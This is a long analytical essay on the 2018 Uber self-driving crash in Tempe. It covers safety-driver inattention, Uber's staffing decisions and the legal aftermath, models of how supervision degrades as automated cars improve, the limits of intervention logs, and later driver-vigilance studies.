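The NTSB's finding of probable cause in the Tempe crash left open whether Vasquez lost vigilance as most people would in her position, broke a rule she knew, or was doing a job that Uber had designed in a way likely to lead to a crash. The difference matters for other trials of automated systems because stricter discipline might stop a driver from streaming a show, but it would do little for one whose attention fades involuntarily.

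### Complacency or a choice

The NTSB described Vasquez's distraction both as "a typical effect of automation complacency" and, at its longest, as "deliberate engagement in visual distraction".

Jonathan Barentine, who oversaw driver training in Tempe, remembered Rafaela Vasquez taking the course so seriously that she seemed stressed, according to Wired's *'I'm the Operator'* (2022). Other drivers told the magazine that they had found it easier to concentrate in the early "wild bronco" days, when the cars misbehaved often and dramatically, than after the cars improved and each driver was alone. These accounts support the case for complacency, because if conscientious people lose focus on a task like this, the task is a more likely explanation than their character.

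On the other side, Vasquez's show was streaming before the car reached a public road, so nothing the car did on that trip could have lulled her into watching it. Uber had gone over the phone ban with her in training. Choosing and starting a show is also a deliberate act, unlike involuntary mind-wandering.

The early start doesn't rule out complacency, because she could have become complacent on earlier shifts. That would be more likely if she first streamed shows after months of uneventful laps than if she did so in her first week working alone. The NTSB describes streaming records only for the night of the crash, so its account doesn't establish when she began.

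### The drivers caught using phones

The best evidence that the problem went beyond one person is that Uber had already caught 18 drivers breaking its phone rule. The NTSB does not say where they worked, so dividing 18 by the 254 drivers Uber employed in Tempe would not give a reliable figure for the share of drivers caught. The 18 probably came from more than one site, since Wired describes drivers fired over phones in both Tempe and Pittsburgh.

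Therefore, probably fewer than 7% of drivers were caught. Managers seldom checked the video, so the share who used their phones was probably higher than the share caught, perhaps much higher.

Two of the fired drivers told Wired what they had done. Adam Caplinger, in Pittsburgh, photographed something at a red light on his first day alone in the car, and reported himself. Managers then showed him video in which he was still typing after the car had moved off, and he did not remember doing it. Flavio Beltran, in Tempe, had designed the poster that warned drivers about phones. In early 2018, after he had spent thousands of miles in self-driving mode, a colleague driving past saw him photographing a plane's contrail.

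Both men said they would not have taken the pictures with a second person in the car. They had an interest in saying so, but the claim is easy to believe. Caplinger's lapse also shows how a small, deliberate act can turn into a longer distraction that the driver doesn't notice.

Uber enforced the rule unevenly. Its disciplinary policy, according to the NTSB, was to dismiss anyone who physically used a phone while operating a test car, yet nine of the 18 kept their jobs. Caplinger lost his job after confessing, which may have discouraged others from doing the same.

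The 18 cases are good evidence of a widespread temptation, but much weaker evidence that most drivers would have gone as far as Vasquez did. They don't show that watching television at the wheel was common. When Wired asked Beltran whether his own lapse was much different from Vasquez's, he said hers was "going above and beyond not doing your job". Other drivers in Tempe who saw the video of her also seemed shocked.

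### A car that needed help about once a lap

Complacency is supposed to develop when a system rarely fails, but Uber's cars needed help often. Cheddar reported a figure of 13 miles per intervention, and according to 12News, even that was a target the cars were struggling to meet.

A year earlier, the cars had been far worse. In one week of March 2017, drivers intervened about every 0.67 miles on Scottsdale Road and every 1.3 miles on a loop by Arizona State University, according to BuzzFeed News' *Internal Metrics Show How Often Uber’s Self-Driving Cars Need Human Help*. If the 2018 cars came close to their target, they had improved about tenfold, though the routes and the method of counting interventions may have changed. Such an improvement fits the drivers' memory that the cars had become less erratic.

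Waymo's much higher figure exaggerates the gap between the two companies, because Google's report to California for 2016 left out routine handovers, which Google said numbered "in the many thousands" a year.

Complacency depends on how often the driver had to act. Vasquez's 73 laps of the 11.2-mile route took about 42 hours (18% of her 234 driving hours), or 35 minutes a lap at an average of 19 mph. At that speed, a car that met the 13-mile target would need help about every 40 minutes. In the 1993 gauge experiments, even the better automation failed 12 times an hour, and people with other tasks to do still missed most of its failures. So a car that is far too unreliable to carry passengers alone can still run long enough without help for its supervisor to become complacent.

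Most interventions had nothing to do with danger. From September 2016 until the crash, Uber recorded only two incidents of its cars hitting something in self-driving mode. One struck a bent bollard, and the other hit a parked car after its driver had taken over to avoid an oncoming vehicle.

Landsberg thought Vasquez's record of uneventful laps was enough to explain her inattention. It probably explains why a glance at a phone felt safe. But she drove those laps over almost eight months, at two or three a week, and spent more than four-fifths of her driving hours on other routes or in other driving. Uber also briefed its drivers on testing or software changes at every shift, which should have reminded them that the car was unfinished. An uneventful record on one route doesn't seem enough to explain streaming a show through a whole trip.

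A lone driver using a phone is in the same position as the people in the experiments who monitored the gauges badly while doing other tasks. But the experimenters assigned those tasks and told people to concentrate on them, whereas Uber told its drivers to concentrate on the road. The experiments therefore help explain why Vasquez didn't see Herzberg in time once she was distracted, but we can't use them to estimate how many drivers would have chosen the distraction.

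### The case against Uber

Barentine told Wired that a solo driver would typically supervise only more mature software, partly because it needs fewer takeovers. Uber switched to one person in each car while its cars still needed help about once a lap. Employees remembered managers demanding that they "crush miles", and by late 2017 the fleet was covering 84,000 miles a week. Some staff understood that Uber wanted to spread its labour costs over more miles, although Uber says cost played no part in the decision.

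Uber also received a specific warning on March 13, 2018, five days before the crash, when Robbie Miller, a manager in its self-driving truck division, emailed executives and lawyers. *Uber Reportedly Warned of Self-Driving Car Crashes Before April Fatality* (Sherman, 2018) describes the leaked email as a warning about frequent accidents. Miller wrote that some drivers seemed poorly trained and that cars had been damaged nearly every other day in February. He urged Uber to put a second person back in each car and sharply reduce the fleet.

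His figure is hard to reconcile with the 37 crashes and other incidents that Uber recorded over 18 months. He may have counted damage that happened under manual control, which the 37 exclude. Five days was also very little time to act on an email, though Uber could have grounded its cars within a day, as it did after the crash.

According to TechYes (2019), Uber argued that its policies and engineering practices added up to a safety plan, but admitted that it had no formal one. Uber's later work undercuts that defence, because it shows that the fault was evidently fixable within months. In the company's own simulation of the crash, software it had by September 2018 recognised Herzberg as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before impact and braked in time.

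Still, experimental software will always have dangerous faults, which is why it needs a safety driver. Uber's more serious design failure was relying on a lone driver whom it hardly ever checked.

### The criminal case

Soon after the crash, Tempe's police chief, Sylvia Moir, said that it would have been difficult to avoid and that Uber was probably not at fault. Within months, after obtaining the streaming records, the police called the crash "entirely avoidable" and calculated that an attentive Vasquez could have stopped more than 42 feet short of Herzberg.

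The Express Tribune's *Uber, distracted backup driver cited by NTSB in fatal self-driving crash* (2019) reports that Arizona prosecutors said in March 2019 that Uber was not criminally liable. In August 2020, Maricopa County prosecutors took the evidence against Vasquez to a grand jury, which indicted her for negligent homicide. She faced four to eight years in prison. The state of Arizona, defending itself in a civil suit by Herzberg's daughter, had argued that Uber was "vicariously liable" for its employee. A court dismissed that suit, and Uber had already settled with the family.

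Vasquez said she had been using the work messaging app Slack to communicate with Uber's base, according to *Death By Uber 4*, a critique by Marc Green, a specialist in human error who has served as an expert witness. In that case, the show could have been playing only as background sound, and the streaming records alone can't rule this out. But she had told the NTSB in April 2018 that she was using the dashboard tablet, with her work phone on the passenger seat.

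Reading messages would have taken her eyes off the road just as watching a show would. She might deserve less blame for it, because an employer that expects drivers to answer messages creates the competing task. Uber's written policy, however, allowed phones for official duties only if they were mounted and hands-free.

The case never went to trial because Vasquez pleaded guilty in 2023 to one count of endangerment. The court sentenced her to three years' probation, TechYes reported. Under Arizona law, endangerment means recklessly exposing someone to a substantial risk of imminent death or injury, and prosecutors do not have to prove that the defendant caused a death. The plea therefore did not settle whether an attentive supervisor would have saved Herzberg.

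### Green's objection to the probable cause

Green agrees with most of the NTSB's analysis but thinks its conclusion contradicts that analysis. He asks why the NTSB named Vasquez's inattention as the probable cause, and Uber's decisions only as contributing factors, if people are inherently poor at monitoring automation and Uber put her in that position. He suspects that the NTSB chose the human failure closest in time to the crash. As evidence that the NTSB habitually blames people, he cites a 2009 review of 27 of its accident investigations, 26 of which named a human as the cause.

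He adds that the NTSB applied this rule inconsistently, because it named neither Herzberg's decision to cross nor the software's failure to brake as the probable cause, though both were just as close in time to the collision. In his view, Uber and Herzberg both had more time and opportunity than Vasquez to prevent it.

This criticism of the wording is fair. Many readers will take "probable cause" as a verdict on who was most responsible, even though the NTSB says it does not assign blame. Its three members could have named Uber's reliance on an unmonitored driver as part of the cause without changing any of their evidence.

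Green goes further and concludes that Vasquez's looking away "had no effect on the outcome", because hardly any supervisor of a highly reliable car would have avoided hitting Herzberg. That conclusion is much harder to accept. A supervisor might have hesitated for much of the NTSB's two to four seconds, but even braking too late to stop would have made the impact less severe.

He also assumes that Vasquez could expect the car to warn her in time, as a Level 3 system should, but Uber had trained her to take over whenever the car did something unsafe, with or without an alert. And he describes the car as highly reliable, though it needed help about once a lap.

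### The moral crumple zone

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term *moral crumple zone* for what can happen to people in Vasquez's position. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, the nearest human operator absorbs the moral and legal responsibility when a whole system fails, which protects the technology and the organisation behind it.

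Much of what followed the crash fits the term. Three days afterwards, Uber's representatives told investigators that the software had recognised Herzberg but done nothing to avoid her, and that avoiding her was Vasquez's job. Prosecutors later charged Vasquez but not the company. However, Uber lost permission to test in Arizona, laid off its Tempe staff and drew most of the criticism in the NTSB's report. The term therefore describes the criminal case better than the crash's consequences as a whole.

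The reply is that an operator who can brake bears some responsibility for a crash. An Uber spokesperson said that the operator's purpose was to "closely monitor and intervene", according to Voice Media Group. Uber had an interest in saying so, but many of the drivers Wired interviewed also accepted responsibility for preventing crashes and took pride in it. Vasquez could not redesign the software or bring back the second person, but she could have left the show off. Excusing her entirely would imply that no safety driver can be trusted with the job, which would be a reason to stop such trials rather than to put all the blame on Uber.

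Her duty and Uber's are compatible because they concern different choices. Suppose each driver had a 1% chance of streaming a show at the wheel in a given month. A driver who did would have little excuse, since 99 in 100 would not. But among 254 drivers acting independently, the chance that at least one would do it that month is about 92%, so Uber had to plan for it.

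## How risk and the test record change as the system improves

A company that expects some of its safety drivers to lapse has to judge the car and the driver together. About a year after the Tempe crash, the safety engineers Koopman and Osyk (2019) set out a way to do this in *Safety Argument Considerations for Public Road Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*. They wanted anyone testing on public roads to write a *safety case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the supervisor is alert and can respond in time, that the supervisor handles failures adequately, and that the car fails in a way people can supervise.

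The last requirement reflects Koopman and Osyk's view that a car can be harder to supervise when it fails less often. It is unusual because most people would expect a safety case to show that the car seldom fails.

### Failures that get past the supervisor

Let *f* be the failure rate and *m* the miss rate. The rate of uncorrected failures, *u*, is then:

u = f × m

Here *m* has to be the share of failures the supervisor misses, which can differ from the share of time she spends looking away. Vasquez looked down for 34% of her last trip. That would be her miss rate only if failures came at random moments, every glance at the road was enough to catch one, and every glance away was long enough to miss one.

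A single miss rate can also hide large differences between the miss rates for different kinds of failure. In *Target-rate effect in continuous visual search*, Chan and Chan (2022) had 30 students watch a screen of slowly changing bars for any that turned green or vertical. In each 15-minute session, one kind of target appeared 60 times and the other 10 times. The students missed a larger share of whichever kind was rare in that session, even though a target of either kind appeared every 13 seconds on average. In another experiment, the researchers found no sign that rare targets made people less alert in general.

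If safety drivers behave similarly, frequent failures of one kind won't keep them ready for a rare failure of another kind. It is therefore safer to calculate the total separately for each kind and add the results:

u = f₁m₁ + f₂m₂ + …

A car might often brake too late behind parked trucks and very occasionally fail to detect a pedestrian. Its driver could step in nearly every time it brakes late and still be unprepared when it misses a pedestrian.

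### Five regions of supervision

Koopman and Osyk divide a car's progress into five regions, from constant failures to practically none:

1. The car fails dangerously all the time, for example by trying to leave the road every few seconds. The supervisor should end the test, and Koopman and Osyk assume that nobody would run such a car on public roads.
2. The car fails fairly often but mostly works. The supervisor expects another failure within seconds or minutes and so tends to stay alert. The main dangers are a clumsy response and, eventually, fatigue.
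3. The car fails infrequently. The supervisor may lose focus and respond late or wrongly, while failures are still common enough to be dangerous. Koopman and Osyk call this range the *valley of degraded supervision*.
4. The car fails very infrequently and detects most of its own failures. Even a rather disengaged driver may be good enough, if the car gives enough warning. A Level 3 car on sale to the public is meant to be in this region.
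5. The car essentially never fails, and the supervisor is there in case that belief turns out to be wrong.

One curve shows the risk for a car that is easier to supervise, and another shows it for a car that is harder to supervise. The second curve includes a range in which the supervised car is more dangerous than an ordinary car with a human driver.

The curves are hypothetical, not fitted to measurements of real drivers, and Koopman and Osyk did not define the regions' boundaries in miles per failure. The laboratory experiments support the general direction of the curves, since people tended to catch a smaller share of failures when automation was more reliable. But most of the experiments compared only two or three levels of reliability, which is too few to show whether the miss rate rises steeply enough to produce a valley.

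### When a better car is more dangerous

Suppose an improvement takes the failure rate from f₁ to f₂ and the miss rate from m₁ to m₂. The rate of uncorrected failures goes up only if:

m₂ ÷ m₁ > f₁ ÷ f₂

The street therefore becomes more dangerous only if the miss rate grows by a larger factor than the failure rate falls. If failures become ten times rarer, the miss rate has to rise more than tenfold. With that change in failures, a rise in the miss rate from 1% to 8% would be a serious loss of vigilance, but the street would still be slightly safer.

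The same condition can describe a whole curve. If the miss rate is proportional to 1 ÷ fᵃ, uncorrected failures are proportional to f¹⁻ᵃ. Improving the car then makes the street safer when *a* is less than 1, has no effect on safety when *a* equals 1, and makes the street more dangerous when *a* is greater than 1.

A supervisor who never causes failures can't make the car more dangerous than it would be alone, because nobody can miss more than 100% of failures. So *u* can never exceed *f*, and the valley has to end. Once the car alone fails less often than the car and driver together did at the start of the trial, the street must be safer than it was then.

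Real supervisors do cause some harm, like the Uber driver who took over and hit a parked car. If supervisors cause *s* failures per mile through mistaken or clumsy interventions, the total becomes:

u = f × m + s

The supervisor does more good than harm as long as *f* × (1 − *m*), the rate of failures they correct, is greater than *s*. A very good car may fail so rarely that this is no longer true.

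### An illustrative trial

The figures below are invented to show how the total could behave. They do not describe any real company.

| Car's failures | Share missed | Uncorrected failures |
|---|---|---|
| One per 100 miles | 0.1% | One per 100,000 miles |
| One per 1,000 miles | 2% | One per 50,000 miles |
| One per 10,000 miles | 20% | One per 50,000 miles |
| One per million miles | 90% | One per 1.1 million miles |

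At first, failures become ten times rarer but the miss rate rises twentyfold, so the danger doubles. The next tenfold improvement leaves the danger unchanged, because the miss rate also rises tenfold. After that, the miss rate has little room left to grow. As failures become a hundred times rarer, it rises only from 20% to 90%, so the danger falls by a factor of about 22.

A driver who starts out very attentive has more room to decline. The danger could double in this example because the first drivers missed only one failure in 1,000. If they had missed half of the failures, the miss rate could at most have doubled, and a car that failed a tenth as often would have made the street at least five times safer.

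Total risk also depends on the number of miles driven, which usually grows during a trial. Companies with testing permits drove more than 9 million miles on California's roads in the year to November 2025, according to California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test* (2026). A rate of one uncorrected failure per 50,000 miles would produce about 180 failures over that distance. A company that expands its fleet because the car has improved could therefore expose the public to more failures even if each mile is safer.

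### Why the miss rate might rise that fast

In the earlier example of a supervisor who glances at a machine at random moments, the best policy let through one fault every 1,000 minutes as the machine improved, until the supervisor stopped looking, so *a* was exactly 1. Allocating attention sensibly can cancel the whole benefit of a better machine, but it can't increase the danger.

That supervisor knew the true fault rate, but a real one has to estimate it, perhaps from the faults they notice. Each missed fault then makes the machine seem more reliable than it is, which gives the supervisor a reason to look less often and miss more. The table compares a supervisor who knows the true rate with one who judges by noticed faults.

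| True fault rate | Missed, if the supervisor knows the rate | Missed, if the supervisor judges by noticed faults | In the second case, one fault gets through every |
|---|---|---|---|
| One in 10 minutes | 1% | 1% | 990 minutes |
| One in 100 minutes | 10% | 11% | 890 minutes |
| One in 250 minutes | 25% | 50% | 500 minutes |
| One in 300 minutes | 30% | 100% | 300 minutes |
| One in 1,000 minutes | 100% | 100% | 1,000 minutes |

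While the machine fails often, the supervisor's mistake hardly matters. Once faults occur less than once every 250 minutes, the supervisor's attention can't settle at any level. They notice fewer faults, so they look less often, notice fewer still and eventually stop looking. The danger then peaks at more than three times its level when the machine failed once every ten minutes.

This is a toy model, and real supervisors also learn from colleagues, near misses and their employer's warnings. Still, the model produces a valley without assuming that the supervisor gets bored, tired or lazy.

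### What an intervention log leaves out

Supervisors' misses also distort the evidence from a trial. Apart from unnecessary interventions, the log contains only the failures that the supervisor noticed, so the logged failure rate is roughly f × (1 − m), where f is the system's actual failure rate and m is the fraction of failures that the supervisor misses.

Suppose a car fails 100 times in some period and its drivers notice 90 of the failures. In the next period the car again fails 100 times, but the drivers have relaxed and notice only 50. Logged interventions fall 44%, from 90 to 50, although the car hasn't improved.

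The company would probably not find out from collisions, because a missed failure usually ends harmlessly. For example, a car that drifts out of its lane hits something only if something is in its path. Waymo simulated what would have happened if trained operators in the Phoenix area had not switched off the automation each time they did so in 2019. In more than 99.9% of cases, the car would not have touched anything, according to *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data*. Many of those cases were routine, so genuine failures must be more dangerous on average. But even if one missed failure in 1,000 led to a collision, the 50 missed failures in the example would have only about a 5% chance of causing any collisions.

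In the illustrative trial, the log would be misleading in two ways. Between the first and second rows, logged interventions fall from 9,990 per million miles to 980. This drop measures the car's improvement almost perfectly, because the drivers still notice nearly every failure, but it doesn't show that the street has become twice as dangerous. Between the last two rows, interventions fall from 80 per million miles to one per 10 million miles, an 800-fold drop, although the car has improved only a hundredfold.

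Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, describe the same weakness in the disengagement reports that California used to require, which recorded occasions when a test car's automation was switched off. They distinguish disengagements that the car starts, after detecting a problem, from those that the driver starts. The driver must keep the car safe in both cases, but in the second the driver must also detect the problem.

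The reports include unnecessary takeovers, which can be identified by replaying them in simulation. They omit false negatives, which are dangerous situations that neither the car nor the driver recognised and that ended without consequences through "good luck". False negatives are much harder to find because nobody recorded when they happened.

Zhao and colleagues explain why a constant correction for missed failures won't work in a trial where the software changes. Better software probably makes drivers less aware of the situation around them and less ready to believe they need to step in. It also changes which failures remain, and drivers may be better at catching some kinds than others. So somebody would have to measure a new correction for each version.

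Zhao and colleagues warn that publishing disengagement rates would give companies an incentive to improve the figure rather than safety. A company can improve its rate by making its car better, but also by choosing easier roads or encouraging drivers to wait longer before taking over.

### How a good log can loosen supervision

A manager who sees interventions fall by 44% has an apparently good reason to spend less on supervision. The company might take the second person out of each car, lengthen shifts or hire less experienced drivers. If these changes make drivers miss more failures, recorded interventions will fall again and the decision will seem right.

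The usual practice Barentine described, in which a driver supervises alone only when the software is more mature, follows similar reasoning. But Koopman and Osyk argue that supervision needs to become stricter as a car goes from immature to moderately mature. In their model, supervision can safely be relaxed only when the car alone is nearly as safe as an ordinary human driver. They also want companies to review the safety case regularly during a trial, since an argument that was sound for last year's car may not be sound for this year's.

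Software can also improve on average while some updates make it worse, as Zhao and colleagues point out, so a downward trend in failures does not guarantee that the latest version is better than the last. Someone extrapolating the trend would not detect a bad update until the next failure came earlier than expected. A safety driver has the same difficulty. Over months with the old version, they have learned where they can trust the car, and they are unlikely to be ready if an update introduces a failure in one of those places.

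### What collisions can add

If the car fails at rate f and the supervisor misses a share m of those failures, then interventions are evidence of the failures the supervisor corrected, f × (1 − m), and collisions are evidence of the ones the supervisor missed, f × m. Adding the two rates would give f if every uncorrected failure left a trace. Collisions generally do, but near misses often leave no trace that anyone looks for.

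Waymo's 2019 data allow a rough version of this sum. Over about 6.1 million miles, cars with a trained operator touched another vehicle or a person 19 times. Simulation suggested 27 more contacts if operators had not taken over. The fleet would therefore have had about 46 contacts without its operators, or one per 130,000 miles, compared with one per 320,000 miles with them.

The operators' miss rate for preventable collisions was probably much lower than 41%, the figure obtained by counting every real contact as a miss (19 of 46). In most of the real contacts, another driver ran into the back of the Waymo, often while it was stopped or nearly stopped. Even a perfectly attentive operator could have done little to prevent these collisions, and the car had usually done nothing wrong.

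The count of 27 avoided contacts depends on Waymo's own models of how other road users would have reacted, which its engineers call informative but not definitive. It is still better evidence than a plain count of interventions, because readers can compare the collisions that operators prevented with the ones that happened anyway.

Supervised miles without a serious crash can also make a car seem safer than it is. Zhao and colleagues cite a calculation by the research organisation RAND that a car needs 275 million miles without a fatality to show, with 95% confidence, that it is as safe as human drivers. With a safety driver present, those miles would be evidence about the car and driver together. If the driver prevented nine in ten of the deaths that the car would otherwise have caused, the car alone could be ten times as dangerous as the record suggests.

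Strong evidence from other sources could reduce the distance the car has to drive. By Zhao and colleagues' method, an assessor who was already 90% confident that the car was a hundred times safer than human drivers would need 69 million miles, while one who was only 10% confident would need 476 million. If the company updates the software after those 69 million miles, the new version has to drive about 19 million more when the assessor is 99% sure that it is no worse than the old one, and about 170 million more when the assessor is 80% sure.

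A supervised stage can reveal a bad car, but it is unlikely to be long enough to establish that a car is very good. Suppose a company completed the 50,000 supervised miles that the California DMV requires without logging a failure. If its drivers had noticed every failure, the company could be 95% confident that the car fails no more than about once in 16,700 miles. If they had noticed only half the failures, the limit would be about once in 8,300 miles. California requires a safety case as well as the supervised miles.

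### Templeton's defence of supervised testing

Even if the danger rises for part of a trial, it might remain low enough to accept. Brad Templeton (2018) made this case in *Safety Drivers for Robocars*, two months after the Tempe crash. He conceded that testing on public roads puts people at risk, and asked how much risk they already accept for smaller benefits.

His main comparison is with teenagers learning to drive. They stay reckless for several years, and practice improves only their own driving, while lessons from one test car can improve every car in the fleet. He also points to pizza delivery, which puts people at risk and provides no benefit to society beyond the food.

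Templeton proposes that the car and safety driver together should be at least as safe as an ordinary driver. By his rough figures, an ordinary driver has a police-reported accident every 500,000 miles, an injury accident every 2 million and a fatal one every 80 million. If the car alone would have a police-reported accident every 5,000 miles, its safety driver can miss at most one in 100 of the failures that would cause one and still meet that standard. If the car alone would have one every 50,000 miles, the safety driver can miss one in ten.

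The permissible miss rate rises as the car improves, so some loss of vigilance is harmless. Koopman and Osyk's valley is the range in which the actual miss rate rises faster than the permissible one and overtakes it. Templeton himself allows for this possibility, calling it a "valley of danger". Cruise control is safe to supervise because it needs help every few miles. An excellent self-driving car hardly needs supervision, but a merely good one might be unsafe.

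He thinks the car's errors and the driver's should be fairly independent, or even offset each other, because drivers concentrate harder in complicated traffic, where the car is more likely to fail. That seems right for difficulties a driver can see coming, but less so for Tempe, where the car failed on a fairly empty road its driver had travelled many times.

In a comment on the essay, Michael DeKort objected that companies should do at least 99.99% of this work in simulation. He expected testing on public roads to cause thousands of accidents, injuries and deaths as cars moved on to dangerous situations. Templeton agreed that an industry with billions to spend should use safer methods if they exist. But he thought simulated sensors were still too unlike real ones, and that nobody would trust a car without a good record on real roads. His last point is hard to dispute, because a simulation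 can test only situations that somebody has thought to include or has recorded on a road.

The defence works only if Uber met the standard, and it probably did not. Templeton puts the rate for ordinary drivers at one pedestrian death per 600 million miles. Even if Uber had kept up its late-2017 pace of 84,000 miles a week for the whole 18 months before the crash, it would have driven only about 6.6 million miles. An ordinary driver would have about a 1% chance of killing a pedestrian in that distance. The chance is higher on city streets, and a single death is a weak basis for estimating a rate, but an ordinary driver would need a lot of bad luck to have this record.

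### Supervised cars in San Francisco

Other companies' records are more favourable to Templeton. In *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems*, Chen and Shladover (2024) compared crashes on San Francisco's city streets between supervised test cars from Waymo, Cruise, Lyft and Zoox and human drivers for Uber's ride-hailing service, whose work is much like pizza delivery.

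| | Miles | Crashes | Crashes per million miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uber's human drivers, 2020 | 139 million | 2,158 | 15.5 |
| Supervised test cars, late 2019 to late 2022 | 9.2 million | 145 | 15.7 |
| Waymo without a driver, 2022 to 2023 | 995,000 | 14 | 14.1 |
| Cruise without a driver, unpaid rides, 2022 to 2023 | 461,000 | 27 | 58.6 |
| Cruise without a driver, paid rides, 2022 to 2023 | 266,000 | 17 | 63.9 |

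The supervised cars crashed about as often as the human drivers but had fewer crashes with reported injuries, about 2.5 per million miles against 3.7. Human drivers don't always report minor crashes to Uber, so their true crash rate is probably higher than recorded, which would favour the test cars further. But some reports on the test cars' crashes may have left out injuries to people outside the car.

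On this evidence, supervised testing in San Francisco met something close to Templeton's standard for ordinary crashes. Deaths are far too rare to compare over 9 million miles, so the evidence can't show whether the same was true of them. The average also covers four companies with software at different stages, so one company could have been in the valley without the others.

Chen and Shladover found that the supervised cars' crash rate rose very slightly over the three years. If the software was improving, this would be consistent with fading vigilance cancelling the benefit. But the pandemic disrupted traffic and testing, and the mix of companies changed. In about half the crashes, the test car was stopped, which means many of them had little to do with the software or the supervisor.

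In 26 of the 145 crashes, the driver switched off the automation just before impact. Some of these drivers may have noticed the problem too late, and others may have responded badly. A log would count these cases as interventions even though the supervisor failed to prevent the crash, so separating them from successful takeovers would make it much more useful.

Comparing driverless cars with the supervised average doesn't reliably show how many crashes supervisors prevent, because the average combines several companies and the driverless cars did more of their driving at night. Cruise's driverless cars crashed about four times as often as the supervised average, and Waymo's crashed slightly less often. Taken at face value, these figures would suggest that supervisors had prevented three in four crashes at Cruise and none at Waymo. Waymo's 14 crashes are also compatible with a true rate anywhere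 from about 8 to 24 per million miles. A fair comparison would need each company's own cars, running the same software on the same streets, with and without a supervisor.

### Locating a real programme on the curve

California has dropped disengagement reports because they "did not provide meaningful safety insights", according to the California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons*. Companies must instead report malfunctions that stop the system from driving reliably and lead the test driver to take over. This excludes precautionary takeovers, but a failure is still counted only if it prompts the driver to act.

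The state's new hard-braking reports don't depend on the driver in this way. Under the version California DMV proposed in February 2026, an event counts if the road has a speed limit of 35 mph or more and braking reduces the car's speed by at least 3 metres per second, at a deceleration of more than 5 metres per second squared for at least half a second. The reports would include many late reactions, but not a car's failure to react. In the seconds before it hit Herzberg, Uber's car slowed by only about 2.7 metres per second, too little to count.

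A company would need to know the car's failure rate and the safety driver's miss rate for several successive versions of the software to find out whether it is in the valley. Measuring the failure rate requires looking for failures in miles where nobody intervened. Reviewers could count the failures in a random sample of recorded trips and in replays of the interventions. The share of these failures that the safety driver did not correct in time would estimate the miss rate. A company could also estimate the miss rate by inserting harmless artificial failures.

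A review like this would take a lot of work for a good car. If reviewers found 50 failures and the driver had missed ten, the miss rate would be somewhere between about 10% and 34%. A car that fails once in 10,000 miles has to drive 500,000 miles to produce 50 failures, which at 20 mph means 25,000 hours of recordings. People watching all of that would soon lose vigilance too, so software would have to pick out the suspicious moments first. Zhao and colleagues think that better monitoring and log analysis might make such data good enough to use.

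The company would then need to break down the results by type of failure, because a low average miss rate could come from hundreds of harmless failures that everybody catches. It would also need to record how long each driver had been on shift and how long they had worked with the car. Otherwise, it couldn't tell whether a rise in the miss rate after an update came from the better software or from a change in the drivers' hours or experience.

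## Attention on the road since 2018: car owners and paid safety drivers

Failures on public roads are too rare for researchers to wait for them, so since 2018 they have either staged hazards in simulators and on test tracks or recorded what people do with their eyes and hands while a car mostly drives itself. Only the staged hazards allow even a rough estimate of how often people miss a hazard.

### Forty minutes in a simulator

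In *Driver Vigilance in Automated Vehicles*, Greenlee, DeLucia and Newton (2018) asked people in a simulated self-driving car to watch for hazards on the road for 40 minutes. By the end, participants detected 30% fewer hazards than at the start, according to *Will automated vehicles take the stress out of driving?* (2018), and they were slower to respond to those they did detect.

In a follow-up, 60 students watched for cars waiting at junctions along a foggy road. A car appeared every two or four seconds and was visible for a third of a second. About one in 19 stuck out 15 inches into the student's lane. Even in the easiest conditions, students caught only about 88% of these dangerous cars in the first ten minutes. Over the whole drive, accuracy fell by 7% to 21%, according to Rice University's *Warning automated cars and their operators fail to detect dangers* (2019).

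Most of the decline in detection came between the first and second ten minutes. False alarms fell too, so the students had probably become stricter about what they counted as a hazard, as people do in many laboratory tasks. They caught fewer dangerous cars when these came faster or in less predictable places, which the researchers took as evidence that watching overloads drivers. If overload were the cause, detection should have declined faster in the harder versions, but it did not decline significantly faster.

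With 48 to 96 dangerous cars an hour, this task is closer to Mackworth's clock than to an ordinary drive. Most research on driver vigilance is less like the clock, so it is hard to compare with the laboratory work. *From Mackworth's clock to the open road* (Cabrall, Happee and de Winter, 2016) reviewed 69 tasks from 39 publications. On average, the tasks based on normal driving clearly shared only 36% of the features of classic vigilance experiments, and the publications left another 46% unspecified. Most of these driving tasks used simulators, and only about half of the simulated roads had other traffic. People can lose vigilance quickly in a simulator, but the rate of decline could be quite different on a real street.

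### Seeing a hazard and waiting for the car

*Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor, Tivesten and colleagues, 2018) reports a test of 106 Volvo employees in a real car on a test track. For half an hour the car drove itself almost perfectly, following another car at about 43 mph. Then the car in front swerved, revealing an inflatable car or a filled garbage bag in the lane about three seconds ahead.

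The first 30 people received only a brief instruction to supervise the car and no reminders. More than a third of them looked away or closed their eyes for over eight seconds at least once. The longest lapse lasted nearly 40 seconds, and one person was asleep when the hazard appeared. The car braked by itself for this group, so nobody crashed.

For the other 76 people, the car did not brake. They had clearer instructions, and the car reminded them to watch the road if they looked away too much. The reminders kept their eyes on the road, but 21 people (28%) still hit the object while looking at it. Sixty of the 76 had also received classroom training about obstacles the car would not handle, and 16 of those 60 crashed.

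Some people who crashed said they had expected the car to act. One had been about to steer but thought the car would do it. In an experiment with 16 people, the five who crashed rated their trust in the car at 6.2 out of 7 on average, and the others at about 3.5. They gave these ratings afterwards, so some of those who crashed may have given high ratings to explain to themselves why they had done nothing.

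The same 16 people had already experienced a failure 15 minutes into the drive, when the car drifted into the next lane and six of them did not correct it. When the garbage bag appeared 15 minutes later, five people hit it. One failure evidently did not put everyone on guard, contrary to what the first-failure effect would suggest.

A test track probably exaggerates the problem. Some people reasoned that hitting a bag in a controlled test would do little harm, and two of the five who hit it said they had decided not to intervene. Few safety drivers would take that chance with a pedestrian. But the experiment supports the point, raised after the Tempe crash, that a supervisor loses time deciding whether the car will brake. As in the gauge experiments, looking in the right direction was not enough. The five people who hit the bag had their eyes on the road throughout the last five seconds,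 so a camera-based monitor would have classified them as attentive.

### Supervising and sleepiness

People may get drowsier when they believe the car will warn them if they need to take over. Figalová, Bieg and colleagues (2023), in *Fatigue and mental underload further pronounced in L3 conditionally automated driving*, recorded the brain activity of 23 people during three 17-minute rides around a test track. They drove on one ride, and on another they had to supervise an automated car constantly, as at Level 2. On the third, the researchers told them the car would warn them in advance if they had to take over, as at Level 3.

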